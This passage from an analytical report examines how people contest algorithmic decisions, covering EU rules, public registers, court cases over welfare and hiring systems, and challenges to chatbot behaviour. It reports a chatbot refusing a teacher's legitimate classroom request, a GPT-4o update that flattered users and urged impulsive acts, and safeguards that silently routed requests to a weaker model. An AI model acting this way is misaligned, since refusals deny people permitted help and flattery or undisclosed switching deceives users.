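- what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. The deployer must update any information that it considers has changed or gone out of date while the system is in use. As in Canada, an affected person cannot demand a new assessment. The Act does not require deployers to publish the full assessment, but public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The part of the database that covers uses such as policing and migration is closed to the public.

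None of this will apply for another year, because the EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament approved a package of amendments to the Act on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 (McGinley, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, then gave its final approval (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new date for the listed high-risk uses, including employment and credit scoring, is 2 December 2027 (Morgan Lewis, *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026). The same date should apply to the right to an explanation in Article 86, since it covers the same systems.

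Dutch public bodies have piloted a similar exercise, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) advised the government to explore how to align it with Article 27 and to make assessments easier to share between municipalities that use the same algorithm. Sharing would save work and help challengers, since an objection that succeeded in one city could be raised in another. But a city might copy an assessment without checking whether its own threshold or population is different.

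### What public registers leave out

People can't challenge a system they have never heard of, so a public register of the systems in use is useful even if it gives little detail. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and national governments followed.

Das and colleagues conclude that Canada's register offers "visibility without contestability". They read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the data the system used. Many mentioned no risks or limitations, even for tasks such as classifying cases, where some mistakes are certain. One entry, for software that verifies identity documents, uses the phrase "when certain criteria are met" without explaining what happens to people whose documents the software misreads. Das and colleagues studied only the entries, so the departments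 may have safeguards that the entries omit.

The register also lists the benefits model with "No trade-offs". Its stated purpose there is to find recalculations that will not result in a change. A reader would have to find the separate impact assessment to learn that the department's worst case was a person missing out on money.

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022, but government organisations had no general legal duty to publish their systems in it. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government organisations had registered only 5 percent of the 433 AI systems they reported to it. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. The unregistered systems may include many minor tools, but a citizen could not use the register to confirm that an agency had no system affecting her.

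In February 2024, the UK government required central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. But by January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register of automated government systems, relying heavily on freedom of information requests. This is some evidence that people who bring challenges want such a list and that the official one has not been enough for them.

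### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An assessment did lead the city of Amsterdam to give up Smart Check, software meant to help decide which welfare applications staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* access to the model and its test results, and they published an account of the project in 2025.

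The city's team had tried to avoid repeating the discrimination of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that did not include nationality, gender or age. In tests on past data, the model still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The team then gave some training examples more weight and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared in new tests on past data.

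The city also heard from people on benefits, through a council that advises it on welfare policy. The council opposed the project, but the city still tested Smart Check on real applications for about three months in 2023.

In this live pilot the model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

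The live pilot seems to have mattered most. If the city had completed only a questionnaire before launch, it could truthfully have written that it had found a bias and corrected it. The pilot showed that a correction that worked on old cases did not work on new applicants. It also let the city compare the software with its caseworkers, so officials could see that they would lose little by stopping. Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes after launch, but by then a department may have reorganised its staff around the software and find it hard to stop using it.

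Openness probably helped as well. The city consulted people who could expect to be investigated, and officials knew that outsiders would see the results. But the journalists' account can't have caused the decision, because it came out afterwards. The council's objections didn't prevent the pilot, though they may have made politicians more willing to act on bad results. After the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch politician who kept a biased fraud detector running would also have taken a considerable personal risk. A different city council could have read the same figures and ordered another round of adjustments.

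Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. They can also pick the wrong people, and the city still has to decide how many honest applicants it is willing to investigate to find one incorrect claim.

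## Lawsuits that changed or stopped a system

Amsterdam gave up Smart Check voluntarily. If a deployer wants to keep using its system, often only a court can order the deployer to stop.

### What a court can do

A judge can require the deployer to hand over internal documents and its officials to testify under oath, which an employee who hears appeals cannot do. When people in Arkansas sued over an algorithm that set their hours of home care, senior officials testified that they did not understand it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. The court later ordered the state to publish monthly counts of the people it had assessed and those it had failed to reassess.

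Courts can also hear a claim from a whole group, which lets claimants show effects that no single case reveals, such as an average cut in benefits or a lower selection rate for women. Before the trial, a judge may forbid the deployer to use the system on the claimants until the case ends, if they will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.

A court reviewing a public body usually decides whether the body acted lawfully, not whether a threshold is right. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of review in Australian law. In a merits review, a tribunal looks at the facts, the law and the policy and can make a fresh decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the agency decided lawfully. If it didn't, the court can order it to decide again, and the agency may then reach the same result by a lawful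 route.

### Which legal grounds reach the value tradeoff

Most successful claims rest on one of four grounds:

| Ground | What the court considers | Does it reach the value tradeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of notice and reasons | Whether people could understand and dispute the decision | No. The deployer can write better notices and keep the threshold. |
| Failure to follow rule-making procedure | Whether the agency announced the new system properly and took comments | Indirectly. The public gets to argue about the tradeoff, but the agency can adopt the same rule again. |
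| Discrimination | Whether the system disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification | Partly. The court can examine how the harm falls on different groups. |
| Disproportionate intrusion | Whether the benefit justifies the interference with people's rights | Yes. The court weighs the competing harms itself. |

In the United States, the argument about notice comes from the constitutional right to due process. Bellovin's *Contestability* traces it to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court case about New York City ending a man's welfare payments without a full hearing. The government must disclose the evidence it relies on so that the person can show it is untrue. *Barry v. Lyon* applied the same principle in 2016, after Michigan had denied people assistance because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for serious crimes. The rule-making argument comes from laws on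 how agencies issue regulations. Some courts treat introducing a new computer system as a change of regulation, which the agency must announce and open to comment.

Discrimination law comes closer to letting people contest the threshold itself. Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women. A cut-off of 70 passes 500 men and 350 women, so the women's selection rate is 70 percent of the men's. A cut-off of 60 passes 650 men and 560 women, which raises that figure to 86 percent. Under the US law on race and sex discrimination in employment, the employer would have to show that the higher cut-off is related to the job and necessary. The women could still win by showing that the lower one serves the employer's purpose equally well. But if the software rejected the same share of qualified men and women, the women couldn't use this law to argue that it rejected too many of both.

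### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas pays for attendants who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until January 2016, when the state began using an algorithm, the Resource Utilization Groups methodology, to set the hours from a standard assessment. The state gained consistency, but people whose needs the assessment captured poorly risked being unable to get out of bed. The people who sued said their hours had fallen by an average of 43 percent, which would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

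In the first successful lawsuit, a federal judge ruled in October 2016 that Arkansas had not adequately explained to a 90-year-old woman why it was reducing her hours of in-home care. The state rewrote its notices but kept the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*.

In January 2017, seven recipients tried a different argument in state court. They said the state had not properly described the algorithm when it proposed the new rule. Within two weeks, the judge temporarily barred the state from reassessing them and cutting their hours under the new method. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order and ruled that the recipients did not have to use the agency's own appeals first. On 14 May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the trial judge ruled for them and barred the state from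 using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule correctly. The judge did not rule that the cuts were too deep.

Stopping the system also caused problems. Federal officials, who help fund the program, told the state that it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). The state adopted an emergency rule instead, and the trial judge held the state in contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the contempt order, though two dissenting justices thought the state appeared to have circumvented the May ruling. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were still waiting for care hours (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*). The head of a care agency agreed that the original cuts were wrong, but said the freeze was keeping elderly people from getting the help they needed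 to live at home.

The replacement, introduced in 2019, was another algorithm. Officials had assured legislators that anyone eligible would stay eligible. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers, reports that the new algorithm found 30 percent of the people it assessed entirely ineligible. Some may have qualified for other care, such as a nursing home, but those who lost all their home care were worse off than if the old algorithm had only cut their hours.

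Many also lost their care before they could appeal. Three people sued over this in May 2019, and the state settled for $460,000 in 2023 (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023)). It also agreed to fix the appeals process, give clearer reasons for cuts and keep key statistics. These changes are useful, but they mainly concern how people contest a result and don't set a more generous standard for who gets care.

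### Houston's value-added scores

Houston's school district used a statistical method called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, given the students' earlier results. The district used the scores in evaluations and dismissed some teachers with low ones. It was weighing the risk of losing a good teacher who got an unlucky score against the risk of keeping a weak one. The private company that designed EVAAS treated its code and method as trade secrets.

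Teachers and their union sued in 2014, arguing that they could not meaningfully challenge a dismissal based on a score they had no way of checking. Their expert examined the source code under supervision and still could not verify the scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate a mistaken score, because rerunning the analysis could change other teachers' results.

The case never reached a final judgment, though Lyons and colleagues describe it as a success for the teachers. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial. He rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution lets a government use blunt tools if they are rationally related to its aims. That October the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal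 fees.

The district had already let its EVAAS contract lapse in 2016. Without the scores, evaluations depended more on principals' classroom observations. A teacher can answer a principal's criticism more easily than a secret calculation, though principals also misjudge people. The settlement still allowed the district to use a score that teachers could check, however strict the cut-off.

### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector

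SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. From 2014, a law let agencies link data in 17 categories, including work, benefits, debts, housing and education. The system flagged addresses that matched a secret risk model, and officials could then investigate the people living there. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state was willing to search the records of thousands of residents whom nobody suspected in order to find a few cases of fraud.

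Civil society organisations sued the state in 2018, and the trade union FNV joined them. They challenged the law itself, so they did not need to find a resident with a wrong risk report. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows interference only where it is necessary and proportionate.

The District Court of The Hague ruled for the plaintiffs on 5 February 2020. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law did not strike a fair balance with privacy. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use it to evade detection. The judges did not order disclosure, but they held the secrecy against the state because they could not check whether the model was sound or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. They declared that the provisions on SyRI had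 no binding force. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system.

Of the four grounds, only this one led a court to weigh the tradeoff itself. But the judges weighed fraud detection against the privacy of everyone searched, rather than false accusations against missed fraud. A more transparent system with better safeguards might have been ruled lawful even with the same error rates.

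No single system replaced SyRI. Residents gained protection from that kind of search, but agencies kept other ways of detecting fraud. A later law, which critics called "Super SyRI", took effect in March 2025 and lets partnerships of public and private bodies share data to fight problems such as money laundering and organised crime. The law requires that people be able to trace and check the results of automated analysis, which addresses one of the court's objections, but it covers some very intrusive forms of data sharing.

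### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS software began issuing fraud findings in October 2013. When a worker's claim for unemployment benefits did not match an employer's records, the software sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer in time, it could issue a fraud finding against her. In some cases it spread her quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual income. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. Michigan had designed the process to avoid missing fraud, and it left claimants to pay for its mistakes.

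The United Auto Workers and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, relying mainly on due process. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August. It agreed in an early 2017 settlement to review past findings and refund people it had wrongly accused. A separate lawsuit for damages reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and in 2022 the court held that claimants could seek money for violations of their rights under the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

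Michigan kept the software for years but required staff to make the fraud findings. The agency's own review suggests how much difference this could make. During the same period, 44 percent of the 22,589 findings that involved staff were wrong, compared with 85 percent of the automated ones, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even if human involvement explains the whole gap, employees still helped make false accusations against nearly 10,000 people. The change was an improvement, but it did not by itself settle how much evidence an employee needed before accusing someone.

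### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the biggest pending American case, Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its software looks only at qualifications. In 2024 the federal court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an "agent" of employers who delegate to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). If Workday loses, it may have to change a product that many employers use.

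In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 and over bring the age claim together, treating Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that might have affected them all. The legal bar at that stage is low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to sue over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people. If appeals courts agree, applicants would have to prove intentional discrimination, which is much harder when a model has learned its patterns from data.

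In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to remove newer claims from the case. She allowed a claim that the software screens out applicants based on signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in work history. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She did not decide whether the software discriminates or order Workday to change it.

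### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives claimants a risk score to help choose whom to check for errors and fraud. It calculates more than 13 million scores a month, using data on over 32 million people. Low income, unemployment and receiving disability benefits raise the score, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). As a result, people with the least money face the most checks, including those who reported everything correctly. The agency could answer that payments which depend on a changing income go wrong more often, so checking them recovers more money.

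Fifteen organisations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined later. They want the court to annul the agency's refusal to abandon the score. *Application Instituting Proceedings* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2024) sets out their grounds, which include disproportionate use of personal data, direct and indirect discrimination, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case. Two of these grounds could bring the value tradeoff before the court, which would have to consider whether the money recovered justifies the surveillance and the extra checks on poor households.

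In January 2026 the agency replaced its model and published the new model's source code, having earlier refused to disclose the version in use. The claimants were challenging a version from 2018, so a ruling on that version alone would leave them to prove much of their case again against the new one. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that an internal study it had obtained covered both versions, and the group says the study acknowledges discriminatory effects. The claimants expected a public hearing in the spring.

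The Conseil d'État has ordered changes to live government software in another case. The court announced in *Public services* that the state must take several measures so that foreigners can properly use ANEF, the online service for their dealings with the administration. But ANEF is a website for submitting applications, and ordering the state to make it usable is much simpler than telling an agency how to weigh income in a risk score.

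### Delay, cost and the choice of cases

Several deployers changed course before a court could rule against them. Michigan ended automated findings four months after the first lawsuit, Houston dropped EVAAS while its case was pending, and Australia abandoned income averaging shortly before the court's order in the Robodebt case. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can be enough to prompt a change, though auditors, journalists and budgets also put pressure on these organisations. An early change helps people sooner, but it can also spare the deployer a ruling that others could use.

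A settlement has a similar disadvantage. The deployer normally admits no wrongdoing, and because no court has decided the dispute, the next group of claimants has to start again. A settlement can still include terms that a judge might not order, such as Arkansas's agreement to keep statistics.

Most people wait a long time for a lawsuit to change anything. Arkansas used its algorithm for 28 months before the statewide ban, and nine years passed between the first MiDAS accusations and the $20 million agreement. People who rely on daily care can't go without it for that long. They also need a lawyer, and Legal Aid of Arkansas admitted in its *ARChoices Update* (2019) that it did not have enough attorneys to take every case. It suspected that many people with too few hours of care never appealed. Winning may not bring compensation either, because US states are often immune from claims for money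 over lost benefits. The lawyers in the later Arkansas case avoided this by suing individual officials, who claimed immunity themselves but lost.

The Arkansas, Houston, SyRI and MiDAS cases are also famous largely because the claimants got some relief, so judging litigation by them would overstate how often it works. Many people never find out that software rejected them, others can't find a lawyer, and some lose cases that nobody writes about. A fair estimate would start from a list of harmful systems and count how many a court had altered, but no such list exists.

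### Deployers who were never sued

Counting only the systems in court may also understate what lawsuits achieve. One ruling can lead many other deployers to check their thresholds, and those changes would not appear in any court record. After the 2025 ruling against Workday, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) encouraged companies that develop or use hiring software to review their practices and reduce their potential liability. Rotterdam is a better example because the city did make a change. It withdrew from its SyRI project in 2019, before the court ruled on SyRI, though residents and the union had also been protesting and the mayor doubted the project's legality.

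Advice from a law firm is evidence that companies are under pressure, but a company can respond by rewriting its contracts or adding a nominal human reviewer. There is little sign that lawsuits have widely deterred the use of algorithms in home care. A *Guardian* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database found that people in more than a dozen US states had fought algorithms that determined their hours of support. Nebraska now sorts disabled people into funding tiers using an assessment from interRAI, the organisation behind Arkansas's first tool. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that 238 families had appealed against their results by the end of January, and that the state agency, which decides the appeals itself, had reversed none of them.

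## Challenging the behaviour of a general-purpose AI model

A chatbot's user usually has only a reply on a screen, whereas a person whose home-care hours are cut gets a letter she can show to a lawyer. Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for an extremist recruitment leaflet so that her class can analyse its techniques. The model declines and offers a general description of propaganda. She thinks this is wrong, but the company has issued no formal decision about her and named nobody who could reverse the refusal.

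The refusal still involves a value tradeoff. Suppose 950 teachers, students and researchers and 50 real recruiters ask for such a leaflet, and the model can't tell them apart. If the model refuses them all, its developer is behaving as if helping one recruiter were at least 19 times as bad as turning away one legitimate user. In a fraud detector, that ratio would correspond to a threshold that officials could look up and change, but a chatbot has no single number like this.

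### Where a refusal comes from

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT. Staff train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it respond to prompts, score the responses with a set of reward signals, and update the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's rules, and liked by users. The weights on these signals influence how cautious the model is, but they affect its answers on many subjects at once.

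The company publishes its rules in a model specification, which sets out how its model should behave and which considerations should take priority when they conflict. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its own a constitution. Developers also put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before each conversation, and a business that builds on the model can add more. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes classifiers that monitor conversations for particular kinds of misuse in real time.

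The teacher therefore can't tell whether the behaviour comes from a written rule, a side effect of training, another company's instructions or a filter. Each would need a different fix, often by a different team.

Users sometimes don't know that a restriction exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards silently sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document. AI researchers protested, and the day after the release Anthropic promised to make every such switch visible and to give software developers a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said. But Anthropic did not change which requests it restricted.

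### What a thumbs-down does

The teacher's quickest option is to explain that she wants the leaflet for a lesson and ask again. If this works, it counts as recourse rather than contestation, and the next teacher may get the same refusal.

She can also press the thumbs-down button under the reply. OpenAI describes two uses for these ratings. Before launching a new version, the company tries it on a small number of users and compares the ratings in aggregate. It can also use ratings as a reward signal in training, so that the model learns to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Neither use involves reconsidering an individual answer.

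A rating carries very little information, since a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was too cautious, too careless, wrong or long-winded. Only the person in the conversation can give a rating, so someone whom a real recruiter later approached with the leaflet could not.

How much ratings influence the model depends on their weight. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and training compares a candid reply with a flattering one:

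| | Quality signal | User-rating signal | Total with 80% weight on quality | Total with 50% weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With these invented scores, training favours candour when quality has more than about 57 percent of the weight, and flattery when it has less. A team that adds a plausible new signal can accidentally shift training towards flattery without deciding that comfort matters more than honesty.

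### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward signal. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that several changes, including the ratings, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

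Before launch, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the episode. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about another day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

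Reversing the update changed the system for everyone who used ChatGPT, and it took days, while the Arkansas lawsuits took years. Public complaints probably helped, though OpenAI also mentions internal signals and doesn't say which mattered most. The update was also unusually easy to reverse, because the earlier version still existed and the company didn't want to defend the new one.

People judging one reply at a time often preferred the agreeable one, which contributed to the fault. Public complaints then helped to expose it, because users could describe a pattern across many conversations and explain why it was bad for them. A developer that counts only ratings will miss this evidence. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the ratings look good.

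### Appeals against account bans

If the teacher kept asking for extremist material, OpenAI might suspend her account, which would give her a formal decision to contest. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the measures the company may take against users, including warnings, account restrictions, limits on sharing content and the removal of forum posts. The list does not include a model's refusal to answer. Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through its support service. The company says it "may reassess" the case and will reverse the measure if the appeal succeeds.

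Anthropic publishes figures for its own ban appeals. The table combines the latest counts, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with those in the 2025 edition of the same page and with the figures for late 2025 that No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, copied from Anthropic:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
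| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold in the first half of 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The counts may also cover more kinds of ban. In 2025 Anthropic's explanation mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, but the latest version adds its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Like other overturn rates, the 11 percent overturn rate doesn't measure what share of all bans were wrong, since only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed.

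A successful appeal gives a person her account back. It does not affect what the model will write for her when she returns.

### Commenting on a model specification

An objection to the rule itself must go to the people who write the specification. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for anyone to reuse, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced an update based partly on comments from outside the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says many changes since the first version came from public feedback, which arrives through forms, published criticism and organised consultations.

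The teacher's request should depend on the kind of rule. The Model Spec contains defaults, which she or a business can override with an explicit instruction, and hard rules, which only OpenAI can change. Any OpenAI employee may propose an amendment, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment, but OpenAI does not describe any duty to answer them or explain why it rejected a suggestion.

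Anthropic tried a more organised form of public input in 2023, when it trained a model on a constitution that members of the public helped choose. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own constitution. The article also raises the problem that principles most participants chose would govern the model for everybody, including users who had rejected them.

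In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes the more basic objection that a company can improve its procedures and still lack the authority to set rules that affect what a large part of the public can read and say, because no political community helped write them. He proposes that public institutions help make the rules, and that people get an impartial review with published deadlines and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the outcome. His argument concerns whether people will accept the rules as rightful, and a publicly written specification could still make a worse choice about the teacher's leaflet than a private one.

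### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI's largest published attempt to involve the public was a 2025 survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

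The researchers then gave a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, the text of the Model Spec and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure partly reflects how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the same text differently, and that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preference data could have influenced its rankings.

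OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the text and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as participants wanting the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally, and nobody asked the participants whether the final versions reflected what they had meant.

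OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, reproduces three of the outcomes:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
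| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work |

The adopted change clarified a permission that the Model Spec already contained in vaguer terms. OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals that would have loosened the model's limits further, although many participants supported them. It had a reasonable argument, since participants had judged each answer separately and had not weighed wider harms such as mass political persuasion. But this means the survey could not settle a value tradeoff. It gave OpenAI information about people's preferences, and OpenAI's staff decided how much weight those preferences should have against other people's safety.

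### A changed text and a changed model

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025 included improvements based on the survey. This is good evidence that public input changed the text, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's behaviour changed as well. OpenAI had earlier released a flattering version of GPT-4o even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

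OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. The company usually writes the text up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and no training process covers every situation that users create.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) tried to measure how closely the company's models follow its Model Spec. They tested the models with 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent, and two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, 84 and 87 percent.

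Guo and Wolfe think most of the improvement is real, but some of it comes from judging older models by rules written after those models were trained. They also warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, since the prompts don't reflect how often each situation occurs or how much it matters. A model could score 89 percent and still fail on the one rule a user cares about.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, found similar gaps at other companies. It tested 16 models from six developers, also using language models as judges. The highest score was 84 percent, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's own constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

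Neither evaluation isolates the clauses that OpenAI changed after its survey. The teacher could persuade the company to rewrite a rule about propaganda and find, months later, that the model still refused her request.

### ChatGPT as a very large online search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first generative AI service to come under the law's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine because it can answer questions and search the web. The threshold is 45 million monthly EU users. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and OpenAI's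 *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September. Anthropic says Claude is well below the threshold.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises the main duties. The company must assess the systemic risks its service creates, including risks to human rights, elections, public health and mental well-being. It must reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain its algorithms to regulators. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach and order it to change its practices.

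These duties could address tradeoffs that an individual complaint does not. A model that flatters users could plausibly harm their mental well-being, and one that refuses too many lawful questions may restrict their freedom to receive information. OpenAI would have to consider both harms, and an auditor could ask how it had balanced them. Their effect depends largely on how closely the Commission reads the assessments. OpenAI reports its user numbers for ChatGPT's search features, so it might also argue that the duties apply less fully to answers the model gives without searching the web.

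The designation does not give the teacher a right of appeal. The DSA's rules on internal complaints and dispute settlement bodies apply to online platforms, which store what users supply and make it available to the public. The law treats search engines as a separate category. Even on a platform, those rules cover restrictions on users' content, accounts or earnings, and a model's refusal to write a leaflet restricts none of these.

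Parts of ChatGPT resemble a platform, since users can publish customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs, and OpenAI runs a forum for software developers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers these as well as the chatbot, and states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the DSA's complaint procedure. A person whose published GPT disappears from the catalogue therefore has a much better claim to an appeal than someone whose question the chatbot doesn't answer. Anthropic also considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be covered by the DSA, and notes that the protections it trains into Claude extend to aspects the DSA doesn't cover.

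The teacher could still complain to a national regulator that OpenAI had broken the DSA, but one disputed refusal would hardly be a breach. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a company directly for breaking the law.

EU users worried about harmful answers can instead report illegal content to OpenAI through a form. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's reporting system in October 2025 and found that it fell short of baseline expectations (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*).

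### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

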